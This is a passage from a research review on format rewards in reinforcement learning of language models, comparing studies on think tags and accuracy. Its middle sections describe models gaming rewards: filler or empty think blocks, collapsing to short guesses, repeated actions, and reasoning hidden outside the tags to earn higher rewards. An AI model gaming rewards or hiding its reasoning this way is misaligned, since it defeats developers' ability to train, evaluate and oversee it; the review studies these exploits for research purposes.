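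*Think Twice* also trained a judge, but favored format checks. It argues that the checks prevent the model from skipping its reasoning and let training distinguish a wrong verdict from a badly formatted one. Without them, both receive the same penalty, which slows learning. The two findings are compatible, because that distinction matters little for a distilled model that rarely makes formatting mistakes.

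*MindCube* (2025) trained a vision-language model to work out the layout of a space from a few views. The model scored 40.6% before training, 49.5% after training with 1 point for format and 5 for a correct answer, and 50.8% after training with the answer reward alone. The gain from removing the format reward is small enough to be chance.

Even when a model has to learn the format, the format reward may soon stop mattering. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to do in-depth research, the format reward reached its maximum early and contributed little after the warm-up phase.

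A team could therefore teach the layout by fine-tuning and leave out the bonus, but fine-tuning can itself lower accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on general instruction data before reinforcement learning, its best average score after reinforcement learning fell from 49.6 with no fine-tuning to 44.6 with 20 steps and 38.9 with 200. They got a similar result with short mathematics solutions. These examples didn't contain the long reasoning found in distillation data, so distilled models may not show the same drop.

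### Search agents with and without the bonus

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) report the largest set of comparisons in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*. They trained base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to answer questions with the help of a search engine. Jin had earlier led the work on Search-R1, which left out the format reward as unnecessary.

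The model reasons in think tags, writes a query in search tags, receives the results in information tags, and repeats this until it writes an answer. The format check follows the whole sequence. It rejects a tag in the wrong place and any text between blocks, though a response can pass without searching at all. With $a_i$ and $f_i$ standing for accuracy and format, as before, the reward is equivalent to

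$$r_i = (1 - \lambda)\,a_i + \lambda f_i$$

where $\lambda$ was 0.2 for the 3B and 14B models and 0.4 for the 7B models. A correct answer in the wrong format therefore still earned 0.8 or 0.6. Since GRPO ignores the overall scale of the rewards, these settings act like format bonuses of 0.25 and 0.67 added to an accuracy reward of 1.

The table shows average accuracy on seven question sets, first without the format reward and then with it.

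| Model size | Algorithm | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | PPO | 30.3 → 38.9 (+8.6) | 32.5 → 33.4 (+0.9) |
| 3B | GRPO | 31.2 → 38.2 (+7.0) | 33.6 → 31.9 (−1.7) |
| 7B | PPO | 43.1 → 43.4 (+0.3) | 38.5 → 37.0 (−1.5) |
| 7B | GRPO | 35.0 → 42.0 (+7.0) | 39.6 → 37.8 (−1.8) |
| 14B | PPO | 47.9 → 45.9 (−2.0) | 43.3 → 45.6 (+2.3) |
| 14B | GRPO | 46.2 → 49.1 (+2.9) | 44.6 → 47.1 (+2.5) |

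In the table, the format reward raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 points for base models and 0.1 for instruction-tuned ones, but accuracy fell in four of the twelve comparisons. These results support Jin and colleagues' conclusion that the reward particularly helps base models, but not their conclusion that it improves performance consistently. Each setting has only one score, so it is hard to tell how many of the smaller changes are due to chance.

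They attribute the gains to base models being worse at following instructions, which makes it harder for these models to call the search engine. The 3B results fit this explanation. With PPO, the format reward raised the base model's average accuracy by 2.2 points on the three sets of general questions and by 13.4 points on the four sets that require combining several facts. Those questions often take more than one search, so the model has to write the search tags correctly several times.

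The 7B base model's results are harder to explain this way. With PPO, it reached 43.1% without a format reward, so it could learn to search from the answer reward alone. With GRPO, it reached only 35.0% without the format reward and 42.0% with it. The benefit of the format reward seems to depend on the algorithm as well as the model.

Jin and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ for the 7B base model with PPO. Small values had little effect, while very large ones lowered final accuracy, which the researchers attributed to overfitting to the format reward. The training reward rose faster with larger values, but it includes the format reward, so the model may not have learned to answer questions any faster.

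DeepSeek's distilled 7B model had already learned to reason before answering, but it was slow to start using the search engine. It reached 34.4% with PPO and only 10.0% with GRPO, while the Qwen base model reached 43.4% and 42.0% under the same conditions. Distillation made the format reward unnecessary in RM-R1, but this task also requires a search format, which distillation hadn't taught the model.

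### When the layout runs a tool

Other experiments with tools also suggest that format matters more when software has to act on the output. *MCP Bridge* (2025) trained Qwen3 models to choose and call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software, with one reward for the choice of tool and another for the format of the call. The models were scored by F1, which combines the share of chosen tools that were correct with the share of correct tools that were chosen.

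The 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.6% with only the tool-choice reward, 73.4% with only the format reward, and 73.4% with both, so leaving out the format reward lowered the score by 4.8 points. The comparison is less exact because each figure is the best result among several training methods. The drop is still plausible, because choosing the right tool is of little use if the software can't read the call.

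*Atlas* (2026), which trains a model to coordinate other models and tools, reports a similar loss. Average accuracy fell from 59.4% to 53.3% without the format reward. The 10-point drop on AIME 2024 amounts to only three questions, but scores also fell by 12.5 points on AMC and 7.4 points on HumanEval, a programming test. *Atlas* attributes the losses to broken tool syntax and to reasoning and actions in the wrong order.

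*FrameThinker* (2025) reports the opposite result. It trains a model to answer questions about long videos by choosing which frames to look at. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model quickly learned to avoid these actions and guess immediately, because a guess safely earned the format reward while an action risked a formatting error and a reward of zero. FrameThinker therefore dropped the format reward. As in InftyThink+, a malformed action still ends the attempt and forfeits the accuracy reward.

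The size of the bonus could explain the different outcomes. Jin and colleagues' format check also accepts an answer without searches, but their bonus was smaller than the reward for a correct answer, and they too found that a very large bonus hurt accuracy. FrameThinker's result is a reason to avoid a large bonus for responses that take no action, but it doesn't rule out a small bonus or one that requires a valid action.

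### Several formats in one training run

The experiments so far used one format at a time. The method in *PrAg-PO*, short for Prompt Augmented Policy Optimization, mixes several formats and gives most of them their own format reward. For each question, the training code picks a prompt template at random and uses it for all eight responses in the group, so GRPO compares only responses to the same instructions.

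The researchers used 13 templates for two of their models and 35 for a third. Some prompt for think and answer tags, some for a separate check of the solution in its own tags, and others for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. As in *SATQuest*, the format reward counts tags regardless of their order. Five of the 13 templates have no format requirement.

The table compares average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems with that of GRPO and DAPO, a GRPO variant that loosens the limits on how far the model can change.

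| Starting model | GRPO | DAPO | PrAg-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.6 | 44.1 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.8 | 54.4 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.7 | 53.9 | 56.2 |

Training also remained stable for longer with PrAg-PO. Runs with a single template collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, while PrAg-PO kept improving past 2,000, though it can still collapse eventually. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model also delayed collapse, but it gave much lower accuracy.

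PrAg-PO also changes the prompts, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the format reward. They also come from each run's best checkpoint, and longer runs have more checkpoints to choose from. A separate test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept the varied prompts and removed only the format rewards. Accuracy was consistently lower, and training collapsed at about 1,500 steps. The model mostly wrote free-form solutions instead of using the requested layouts.

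This is partly because the answer extractor reads the answer from a box whichever template the model receives, so the accuracy reward doesn't encourage the model to use the tags. The test therefore shows that the format rewards kept the model using different layouts, but not that think tags improve reasoning. The fully trained model was about equally accurate with every template, including those without tags.

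### Comparing the results

The table groups the comparisons by the model's starting point. It omits Open-Reasoner-Zero because Hu and colleagues trained no matching version with a format reward. It also omits Tang and colleagues' study because they compared two format rewards with each other.

| Source | Starting model | Reward for the format | Effect of including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B base | −1 without a box | Collapse |
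| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B base | −1 without a box | Accuracy fell late in training |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5 base, three sizes | Bonus, strict tag order | +4.0 points on average |
| *PrAg-PO* | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B base | Bonus, tags in any order | Higher accuracy, later collapse |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned, three sizes | Bonus, strict tag order | +0.1 points on average |
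| Zhang and colleagues | Vision-language model familiar with the tags | Bonus, both pairs of tags | Nearly identical training curves |
| Chen and colleagues | Distilled models | Bonus | No significant difference |
| *MindCube* | Vision-language model | Bonus, a fifth of the answer reward | −1.2 points |
| *MCP Bridge* | Qwen3-8B | Reward for a readable tool call | +4.8 points (F1) |
| *Atlas* | Tool-using agent | Reward for the format, including tool syntax | +6.1 points |

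Whether removing the format reward changes accuracy depends largely on the starting model. Models that already follow the format gain little from a reward for it, and Jin and colleagues found this difference between models even with the same task and reward. The effect also depends partly on what the format is for, since the tool-using models in MCP Bridge and Atlas needed it to complete the task.

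How precisely the check specifies the layout explains less of the difference in results, since accuracy was higher with both Jin and colleagues' strict sequence and PrAg-PO's simple tag count. The size of the penalty for a formatting mistake may matter more. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, a correct answer in the wrong format lost at most 40% of its reward, while in Zeng and colleagues' experiment it got the lowest possible score.

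The results for base models are hard to reconcile. Zeng and colleagues used a different task, format and penalty for mistakes than Jin and colleagues did, and their Llama result also involves a different model family. Any of these differences could explain why one found harm and the other a benefit. All the base models that gained from a bonus were Qwen models, which tend to follow instructions unusually well for base models.

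None of these comparisons tests a small bonus for think tags on ordinary mathematics problems with a base model that rarely writes the tags. A suitable test would be to train Llama-3.1-8B several times with the bonus and several times without it, using the same prompt and answer extractor. If the extractor could read answers outside the tags, the test would also show whether the bonus does harm even when correct answers in the wrong format still earn credit.

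## How models earn the bonus without reasoning

A format check can confirm that a response has a think block, but not that the block contains reasoning. Several teams have caught models collecting rewards with filler, a restatement of the answer, or no reasoning at all. Others have written rules against these tricks without reporting that their own models used them. Such rules are weaker evidence that models do this, because they show only what the developers were worried about.

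### The exploits in Logic-RL

Xie and colleagues monitored their model's responses during training and revised the reward as they found new exploits. Under their early rules, they saw seven kinds of bad response. Their main fix was to require each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order. The table gives a judgment of whether that rule alone would stop each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Does counting and ordering the tags stop it? |
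|---|---|
| Skipping the thinking and answering directly | Partly, because an empty think block still passes |
| Reasoning inside the answer tags | No |
| Guessing repeatedly without proper reasoning | Only if each guess has its own tags |
| Adding irrelevant nonsense to the answer | No |
| Giving the right answer in a form the extractor can't read | No |
| Thinking again after answering | Yes, if the model reopens the think tags |
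| Repeating the question or writing "thinking process here" | No |

Two of the seven aren't clear cases of reward hacking. A right answer that the extractor can't parse loses reward, and a model that thinks again after answering may be correcting a mistake. The phrase "thinking process here" probably comes from the prompt, which has the placeholder "reasoning process here" inside the think tags. A model that copies the placeholder is following the example literally, and it fills the block with only a few words.

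The revised rules also require an answer that code can extract and a think block with genuine reasoning. Code can easily count tags, but Xie and colleagues don't explain how their code would recognize genuine reasoning.

On top of the format score of 1 or −1, the answer scores 2 if it is fully right, −1.5 if it is wrong, and −2 if it is missing or unreadable. A malformed response presumably also gets −2 for its answer, since the code checks the format first.

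| Response | Format | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well formed | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong, well formed | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Well formed, but no readable answer | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Malformed | −1 | −2 | −3 |

A wrong answer in the right layout scores 2.5 points more than a malformed response, so the model has a strong incentive to use the layout even when it can't solve the puzzle. But guessing pays badly. The model has to say of every character whether they are a knight or a knave, so a puzzle with $n$ characters has $2^n$ possible answers. If a well-formed answer is right with probability $p$, its average reward is

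$$3p - 0.5(1 - p) = 3.5p - 0.5$$

A blind guess therefore earns an average of −0.06 on puzzles with three characters, the smallest in the training data, and −0.47 on puzzles with seven, the largest, compared with 3 for a solved puzzle.

Xie and colleagues call the final reward "nearly unhackable". The trained model clearly learned to solve the puzzles. Its responses grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 over the first 1,000 steps, and it solved 67% of puzzles with eight characters, which were not in its training data and which a blind guess gets right once in 256 attempts.

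That is good evidence that training worked, but weaker evidence that the rules are hard to exploit. Xie and colleagues don't report how often each exploit occurred before or after they changed the rules. The puzzles themselves may have discouraged much of the exploitation, because guessing at them is nearly worthless. The same rules could fail on a task where a guess is often right.

### The collapse to nine tokens

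In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained models to predict which of two ideas for a research goal did better on a benchmark. In their main experiments with Qwen3-8B, the model gained 3 points for the right label and lost 3 for a wrong one. It also gained or lost 0.5 points depending on whether it used the think tags, and another 0.5 depending on whether it included the marker "Answer:". The reward did not depend on what the think block contained.

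One run used reinforcement learning without first showing the model examples of reasoning. Near step 24,000, the responses suddenly became much longer and the reward fell sharply. The responses then shrank to nine tokens and stayed at that length, while the reward recovered to about its earlier level. The model was writing just enough to earn the format reward and state a label.

The scoring may explain why this happened. A response that reached the 3,600-token limit without closing its think block or giving a label would score −4. A nine-token response scored 4 if it was right and −2 if it was wrong, so even a blind guess averaged 1. Once responses began to run too long, very short ones would have scored much better. This explanation fits the order of events, but Mule and colleagues didn't test it.

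The shortcut is easy when the model chooses between two options, because a guess is right half the time. Short answers therefore earn plenty of reward from the start, and the model can improve them without writing out any reasoning, by learning which kinds of idea tend to win. Mule and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model to output only the label, and it reached 77.1%, the highest accuracy of any model on their main test. They counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

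The format reward probably didn't cause the collapse, since a model rewarded only for the label would have had no more incentive to reason. In *Think Twice*, where the model also chose between two options, it skipped its reasoning when there were no format checks. But the format reward didn't prevent the collapse either, because once every response in a group has the tags, a right answer in nine tokens gets the same advantage as one reached through careful reasoning.

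Mule and colleagues then penalized responses shorter than 600 characters and strengthened the penalty for drifting from the original model. The model met the length requirement by repeating three or four sentences before giving its label, instead of going back to reasoning.

Fine-tuning the model on examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning worked better. The model then kept generating coherent reasoning under DAPO, but under Dr. GRPO its reasoning got shorter during training and often became superficial. For example, it would generate the claim that one idea was better because it was more recent, even when neither description gave a date.

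| Training of Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | Main test | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on labels only | None | 77.1% | 63.4% |
| DAPO alone | Collapsed, or repeated sentences with the length penalty | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Reasoning examples, then DAPO | Coherent | 71.4% | 61.8% |
| Reasoning examples, then Dr. GRPO | Shrinking, often superficial | 71.4% | 67.5% |

It isn't clear whether the scores for DAPO alone come from the nine-token model or from the version with the length penalty. Either way, coherent reasoning did not improve accuracy on these two tests, and an accuracy reward can't be expected to preserve reasoning that doesn't improve accuracy.

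### Answering without looking at the video

The model in *FrameThinker* guessed instead of requesting frames when the format reward was large. Each turn consists of a think block and an action, which can be a request for more frames, a request for the frame number at a given time, or the final answer. Because answering counts as a valid action, a think block followed by an immediate guess earned the full format reward.

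The ablation compared training with and without the format reward on video questions that require searching for clues. With the reward, the number of actions fell rapidly early in training. This is direct evidence that the model explored less, but it doesn't necessarily mean accuracy fell, since the model can answer some questions from the frames it gets at the start.

The bonuses that FrameThinker tried in place of the format reward created new loopholes. One gave 0.2 points for requesting a frame number at least once, whether or not the final answer was right. When asked about balloons bursting at 0:22, the model requested that timestamp's frame number three times, got the same number each time, and answered without looking at any more frames. Its think blocks were full of sentences such as "I need to find the question's question."

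FrameThinker attributes this to the bonus being easier to get than a correct answer. That explains the first request but not the second and third, which earned nothing extra. The model probably repeated its requests because GRPO reinforced the useless ones and the filler along with the one that earned the bonus.

Another bonus gave 0.2 points for each additional turn, up to 0.6. The average number of turns rose above three, then collapsed at around step 270. In an example from the collapsed model, the think block just copied the action. When only correct answers earned the bonus, training still collapsed, at around step 170. The same condition did prevent collapse when the bonus was for particular actions.

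Even then, the model sometimes took actions that contradicted its reasoning, for instance by deciding on one stretch of video and requesting another. FrameThinker therefore added a rule-based check that gives zero reward to an attempt if it does any of the following:

- repeats an identical action
- asks for a frame number and then ignores it
- requests different frames from those named in the think block

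Comparing the think block with what the model does next is a more demanding test than looking for tags, and it also improved accuracy. But a think block that only copies the action always agrees with it, so a block with no reasoning could still pass.

### Think blocks that only state the answer

A think block can also be relevant but contain no reasoning. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) gives an example from medical multiple-choice questions. Asked how to treat a patient with itchy, watery eyes, the model wrote in its think block that ketotifen eye drops were the most appropriate treatment, then answered B. The response had all the right tags, but it didn't weigh the symptoms or the other options.

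In Bin Tarek and Beheshti's other example, the model reasoned through the options before opening a think block instead of inside it. They credit an earlier project, Med-RLVR, with identifying both behaviours, and they propose a penalty for each.

One method detects a bare answer by using a small language model to measure how similar the think block is in meaning to phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity score exceeds a threshold, the method subtracts that score from the reward. It also subtracts a fixed amount when too many words come before the think block, to discourage reasoning outside the tags. The method reportedly led to less reward hacking than the baselines, with good accuracy.

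Both penalties have gaps. The similarity score covers the think block as a whole, so a model could probably lower it by adding unrelated sentences. The list of suspicious phrases includes "We can conclude the answer is", so a short but genuine derivation that ends with those words could be penalized. The basic reward gives −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format, but its definition doesn't cover a right answer in the wrong format, which a model that reasons well outside the tags would often produce.

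A cruder rule with the same aim greatly reduced accuracy. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 reward functions. They added each one to a fixed set of format and accuracy rewards and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K for 500 steps. One function gave −1 if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the think block and 1 if it didn't. The model trained with it learned to keep the correct number out of its reasoning and then guess. Its accuracy was 5.5%, compared with 43.8% for the model trained on the fixed rewards alone.

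### Repeated answers and duplicated tags

Two of the observed cases involve repetition. Xie and colleagues saw their model guess repeatedly and return to thinking after answering. In FrameThinker, a bonus for requesting frames led the model to put several requests into a single turn.

In both cases the model repeated blocks, but neither case shows that it gained reward by exploiting the extractor. Xie and colleagues don't say which guess their early code graded, so the extra guesses may have earned nothing. FrameThinker's model could have been repeating itself for the same reason as in the balloon example.

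Several projects guard against duplicates anyway. Ahmadi and colleagues' fixed rewards include 0.5 for each of the four tags that appears exactly once and −1 for each that is missing or duplicated. A second answer block duplicates two tags, which lowers the tag score from 2 to −1. This 3-point loss equals the reward for a correct answer, so a second guess would rarely be worth it.

*MemHarness* (2026), which trains agents to use a memory of past experience, has a much milder rule. Each step must contain exactly one think block and one action block, but this requirement is one of three equally weighted parts of a format score worth at most 0.1, while completing the task earns 10. Breaking the rule therefore lowers the reward by about 0.03, which matters mainly when every attempt in a group fails.

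Duplicates are harder to handle when the prompt asks for several answers. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) trains models to give a fixed number of numbered answers and ignores any beyond that number. One of the methods it tests adds up the scores of all the answers, so a model could multiply its reward by repeating a good one. To prevent this, the code keeps the first copy's score and gives the others zero. In most tasks, it treats answers as duplicates if they receive identical scores, which also catches reworded answers. The paper's main method uses the best score instead of the sum, so repeats can't raise the reward.

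### Rules against empty thinking

The simplest fix for empty think blocks is to penalize them. *Structure Over Scale* subtracts 0.6 points, a substantial penalty because the paper doesn't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation. An otherwise well-formed response with an empty think block keeps only 0.15 of its 0.75 format points, but adding a single word to the block would restore the other 0.6.

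Other rules set a minimum length. *HUOZIIME* (2026), which trains a text-input system that runs on the user's device, gives 0.2 for a valid think block with a length from 1 to 300. *TwiSTAR* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to recommend products, gives 1 for a think block of at least 20 characters and −1 for anything shorter. The phrase "thinking process here", which Xie and colleagues caught their model using as filler, would meet that minimum because it has 21 characters.

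Rules can also check for signs of structure. The most successful of Ahmadi and colleagues' 50 functions gives 3 points for a think block with at least three non-empty lines, 2 for two lines and 1 for one. The second most successful checks for an arithmetic expression.

The table shows how little each rule requires. Mule and colleagues observed the filler in their row, while the rest is hypothetical.

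| Rule | Source | Filler that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Think block isn't empty | *Structure Over Scale* | One word |
| Length of 1 to 300 | *HUOZIIME* | One character |
| At least 20 characters | Cao and colleagues | "thinking process here" |
| Response of at least 600 characters | Mule and colleagues | Three or four repeated sentences |
| At least three non-empty lines | Ahmadi and colleagues | Three lines of one word each |
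| Contains arithmetic | Ahmadi and colleagues | "1 + 1" |

A longer minimum forces the model to write more, but the reward doesn't penalize extra tokens, so the model loses almost no reward by adding filler. Structure Over Scale also subtracts 0.5 for excessive repetition, which might have caught the repeated sentences in Mule and colleagues' run but wouldn't catch filler that varies from line to line. Any rule based on surface features has this weakness, including Tang and colleagues' stricter format, which stopped garbled text after the answer but couldn't measure the quality of the thinking.

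An upper limit on length can do more harm than the filler it prevents. Another reward function from Ahmadi and colleagues gave 3 points for a think block of 100 to 400 characters and −1 for any other length. The model learned to write short, incomplete derivations, and its accuracy was only 9.4%. HUOZIIME also has an upper limit, but suggesting text as someone types probably takes less reasoning than solving a word problem.

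These rules are still useful for catching responses with the least reasoning, including think blocks that a model leaves empty by accident. They are least reliable on tasks that the model can do without reasoning, which is where they are most needed. Some developers use empty think blocks deliberately to get direct answers, and a penalty would be counterproductive for them.

### Looking for padding on GSM8K

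Ahmadi and colleagues' line-counting function is easy to satisfy, so they checked whether the model trained with it was padding its reasoning in its responses to all 1,319 GSM8K test questions.

| | All responses | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lines in the think block | 6.13 | 6.47 | 5.51 |
| Share of lines with arithmetic | not given | 63% | 51% |

The function gives nothing extra after the third line, so padding for the bonus alone wouldn't explain why the median response had six. Right answers also had more lines and more arithmetic than wrong ones, even though harder problems usually need more steps and produce more mistakes, which could have made the wrong answers longer. Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support the claim that the model used the simplest form of padding, but acknowledge that the model could be using subtler ways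 to earn the bonus.

Ahmadi and colleagues describe the suspected trick as adding empty lines, but their function ignores empty lines, so that trick would never have earned the bonus. The more plausible trick is adding lines of words with no useful content, and more than a third of the lines in right answers contained no arithmetic that the audit could detect. Some of these were probably legitimate, such as a line that restates a quantity from the question. The audit doesn't give line counts for the model before training or for the run with only the fixed rewards, so it can't show how many lines the bonus added.

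Another of their runs offers indirect evidence that the reasoning was useful. One reward function gave 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of thinking and fewer points for a correct answer with more thinking. The model ended up writing near-empty think blocks followed by arbitrary numbers, and 1,270 of its 1,319 answers were wrong. It still collected reward, because the fixed rewards gave 3.5 points to a wrong answer in the right layout.

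The line-counting model, by contrast, got 64.9% of the questions right. If it couldn't solve many of these word problems without writing out the steps, its think blocks are unlikely to have been pure filler. Mule and colleagues' two-way choice didn't require written reasoning in the same way, since the reward recovered after the reasoning disappeared.

The result may not hold for longer training. Ahmadi and colleagues stopped after 500 steps, while Mule and colleagues' model collapsed near step 24,000. Both used a group size of four. An audit early in the longer run could have missed the problem.

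## Whether the tags show where the reasoning happens

A think block without filler can still mislead a reader. DeepSeek's interpretability argument for the format reward assumes that the text between the think tags produced the answer and the model did no reasoning elsewhere. Either assumption can fail without the other. A model can write sensible steps that contribute nothing to its answer, or leave the think block empty and work out the problem in its reply.

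### Reasoning in no-think mode

Hybrid models such as Alibaba's Qwen3 series have two modes that use the same weights. In think mode, the model opens a think block, reasons at length, closes the block and answers. In no-think mode, the prompt template supplies a closed think block containing only line breaks, so the model goes straight to its reply.

In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models in no-think mode with GRPO on mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. The checker required the answer on a line beginning "Answer:", but think tags had no effect on the reward. The table shows how the 8-billion-parameter model did on 90 AIME problems.

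| | No-think, before training | No-think, after training | Think mode, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Average length in tokens | 2,700 | 7,200 | 16,000–18,000 |
| Reflection words per response | 1.3 | 13.0 | about 120–130 |

Reflection words, such as "wait" and "alternatively", usually signal that the model is checking its work or changing its approach. The two smaller models changed in the same direction, but by less.

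Zhu and colleagues call this thinking leakage. They think most of the gain comes from partly switching the think mode's existing reasoning back on, and little from learning to reason better. They also compared the probability the original model gave each response after a think prompt with the probability it gave the same response after a no-think prompt. By this measure, the trained 8B model's response looked more like thinking than a no-think response from the original model in 94% of comparisons.

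A format reward wouldn't have prevented this. The template supplies the tags, so a check covering both the prompt and the response would find the same empty block every time. Every response would then earn the same bonus, which GRPO cancels out.

### Tracing the gain inside the model

Longer responses with more second thoughts could also reflect a new skill that happens to look like thinking. To test this, Zhu and colleagues looked at the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. They ran the original 8B model on the same text after each of the two prompts and picked eight directions per layer that captured the main differences between the modes.

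Then, while the trained model wrote its responses, they replaced the part of its activations along those directions with the original model's values. Accuracy fell from 0.411 to 0.244. The original model scored 0.189 in this test, so the replacement removed 75% of the gain from training (0.167 of 0.222). The reverse replacement raised the original model's accuracy to 0.300, recovering half the gain.

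| Directions exchanged | Gain removed from the trained model | Gain transferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight that separate the two modes | 75% | 50% |
| Eight with the most variation overall | 22% | 25% |
| Eight chosen at random | −3% | 10% |

These percentages are rough, because each is based on 180 responses and even random directions appeared to transfer a tenth of the gain. But the difference between 75% and 22% is large, and Zhu and colleagues chose that comparison in advance.

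Zhu and colleagues also exaggerated the training by multiplying the change in the weights. At three times the original change, accuracy reached 0.72, and 51% of responses contained a closing think tag. The original model had never written one in 1,260 no-think responses, and the reward gave no credit for it. Across all the exaggerated versions, the model closed a block it had never opened, typically 91% of the way through the response, compared with 92% in think mode. None of these versions beat the original model's think-mode accuracy, although they tried the different multipliers on the same 90 problems.

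The signal that keeps the model in no-think mode passes through a few attention heads, which carry information between tokens. When Zhu and colleagues blocked attention to the empty think block in the 5% of heads that attend to it most, the original 8B model's activations moved 78% of the way towards think mode. Doing the same in randomly chosen heads moved the activations 3% of the way. Much of the change from training also passed through those 5% of heads, so training seems to have weakened the empty block's effect.

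GRPO can cause this without any reward for thinking. Among responses to the same question, correct ones tended to look slightly more like thinking than wrong ones, so reinforcing correct answers also reinforced that style. In a trial update, the normal advantages moved the model towards think mode, while advantages shuffled within each group moved it slightly away.

The experiments show that an empty think block is poor evidence that a model isn't reasoning. They don't rule out that the model learned something new, because a quarter of the gain remained after the exchange, and Zhu and colleagues ran that test only on the 8B model.

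### When the reward pays for not thinking

Zhu and colleagues' model received no extra reward for reasoning outside the tags. Some methods for training hybrid models create an incentive to do this, because they give a higher reward for a correct answer without thinking, to save tokens on easy questions. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines several methods that use this kind of reward. Most of them put the opening think tag in the prompt and count a response as non-thinking if it begins with the closing tag.

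One of these methods, AutoThink, gives 1 for a correct answer with thinking and 0 for a wrong one. Without thinking, a correct answer earns 2 and a wrong one −1. If the model is right with probability $p$, the expected rewards are

$$\text{thinking: } p \qquad\qquad \text{non-thinking: } 2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

If the model closes the thinking block immediately and then reasons just as well in its reply, it earns more than it would by reasoning inside the tags whenever its accuracy $p$ is above one half. At 80% accuracy, it earns a reward of 1.4 instead of 0.8.

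The model trained with AutoThink sometimes reasoned outside its thinking block. After the first stage of training, responses labelled non-thinking averaged 10,845 tokens on AIME 2024, compared with 11,976 for those labelled thinking. In one example, the model closed the block at once, reasoned at length with "Wait" and "Alternatively", wrote a second closing tag, and then gave a correct solution, which earned the higher reward.

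To remedy this, Gan and colleagues set a separate length limit for each question. The code averages the length of the solution after the closing tag, across responses that used the think block, and doubles it. If two such solutions have 400 and 600 tokens, the limit is 1,000. A non-thinking response over the limit receives −2 even if its answer is correct. If no response to the question used the think block, the limit defaults to 1,000 tokens.

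The table compares this with other methods, all starting from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, which averaged 37.0% on the same five mathematics tests.

| Method | Safeguard against hidden reasoning | Tokens, non-thinking | Tokens, thinking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoThink, first stage | None | 5,876 | 9,712 | 34.5% |
| AdaptThink, default setting | One length limit for all questions | 2,281 | 9,104 | 36.1% |
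| Thinkless | Fine-tuning on examples of both modes | 402 | 8,761 | 36.1% |
| Gan and colleagues | A length limit for each question | 837 | 6,736 | 41.0% |

Thinkless has the shortest non-thinking responses, but its figure excludes the two AIME sets, where it always used the think block. It also needed about 2 million fine-tuning examples, 50 times the number of problems used for reinforcement learning.

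The most direct evidence of the length limit's effect comes from removing it. By step 500, words such as "Wait" appeared in 94.2% of non-thinking responses without the limit and 5.1% with it. Word counts can miss reasoning phrased in other ways, but the short responses also suggest that the limit worked.

The limit has two weaknesses. The model rarely used the non-thinking mode, choosing it for only 1.7% of AIME 2024 responses and 29.4% of AMC 2023 responses. The limit also works only if the solution after a normal think block contains no reasoning of its own. If reasoning spread into those solutions, they would get longer and the limit would rise with them.

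### Think blocks that don't help

The other assumption is that the text inside the tags contributes to the answer. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not To Think*, tested whether models that handle images need to write such text during training. In one version of the training, they used think and answer tags and gave 1 point for the format and 1 for a correct answer. In the other, they told the model to answer directly, dropped the format reward, and gave 1 point only if the whole output matched the correct answer.

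Li and colleagues first trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL model to classify images, using four examples per class. Accuracy across 11 datasets averaged 84.39% without thinking and 81.25% with it. They count ten wins for direct answers, but one of those was a tie. A dataset of car models accounts for more than a third of the average difference. Training on ImageNet took 94 minutes with direct answers, compared with 1,587 minutes with thinking.

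They then tried harder tasks and added a version in which the model answers first and explains afterwards.

| Test | Model size | Think, then answer | Answer, then explain | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial questions (CVBench) | 2B | 70.4 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| Spatial questions (CVBench) | 7B | 80.4 | 81.6 | 80.7 |
| Visual puzzles (PuzzleVQA) | 2B | 52.5 | 64.7 | 70.9 |
| Visual puzzles (PuzzleVQA) | 7B | 66.6 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
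| Mathematics with images (MathVista) | 2B | 44.9 | 48.5 | 48.8 |
| Mathematics with images (MathVista) | 7B | 64.6 | 62.0 | 59.1 |

Thinking first helped the larger model with mathematics but hurt both models on puzzles. The format reward probably didn't cause the harm on puzzles, because the answer-first version also had one and did better on them. Li and colleagues suggest that putting reasoning before the answer slows learning on these tasks, and that verbal reasoning about a visual puzzle may introduce errors. They also found that most of the 2B model's reasoning was trivial and did little to support its answers.

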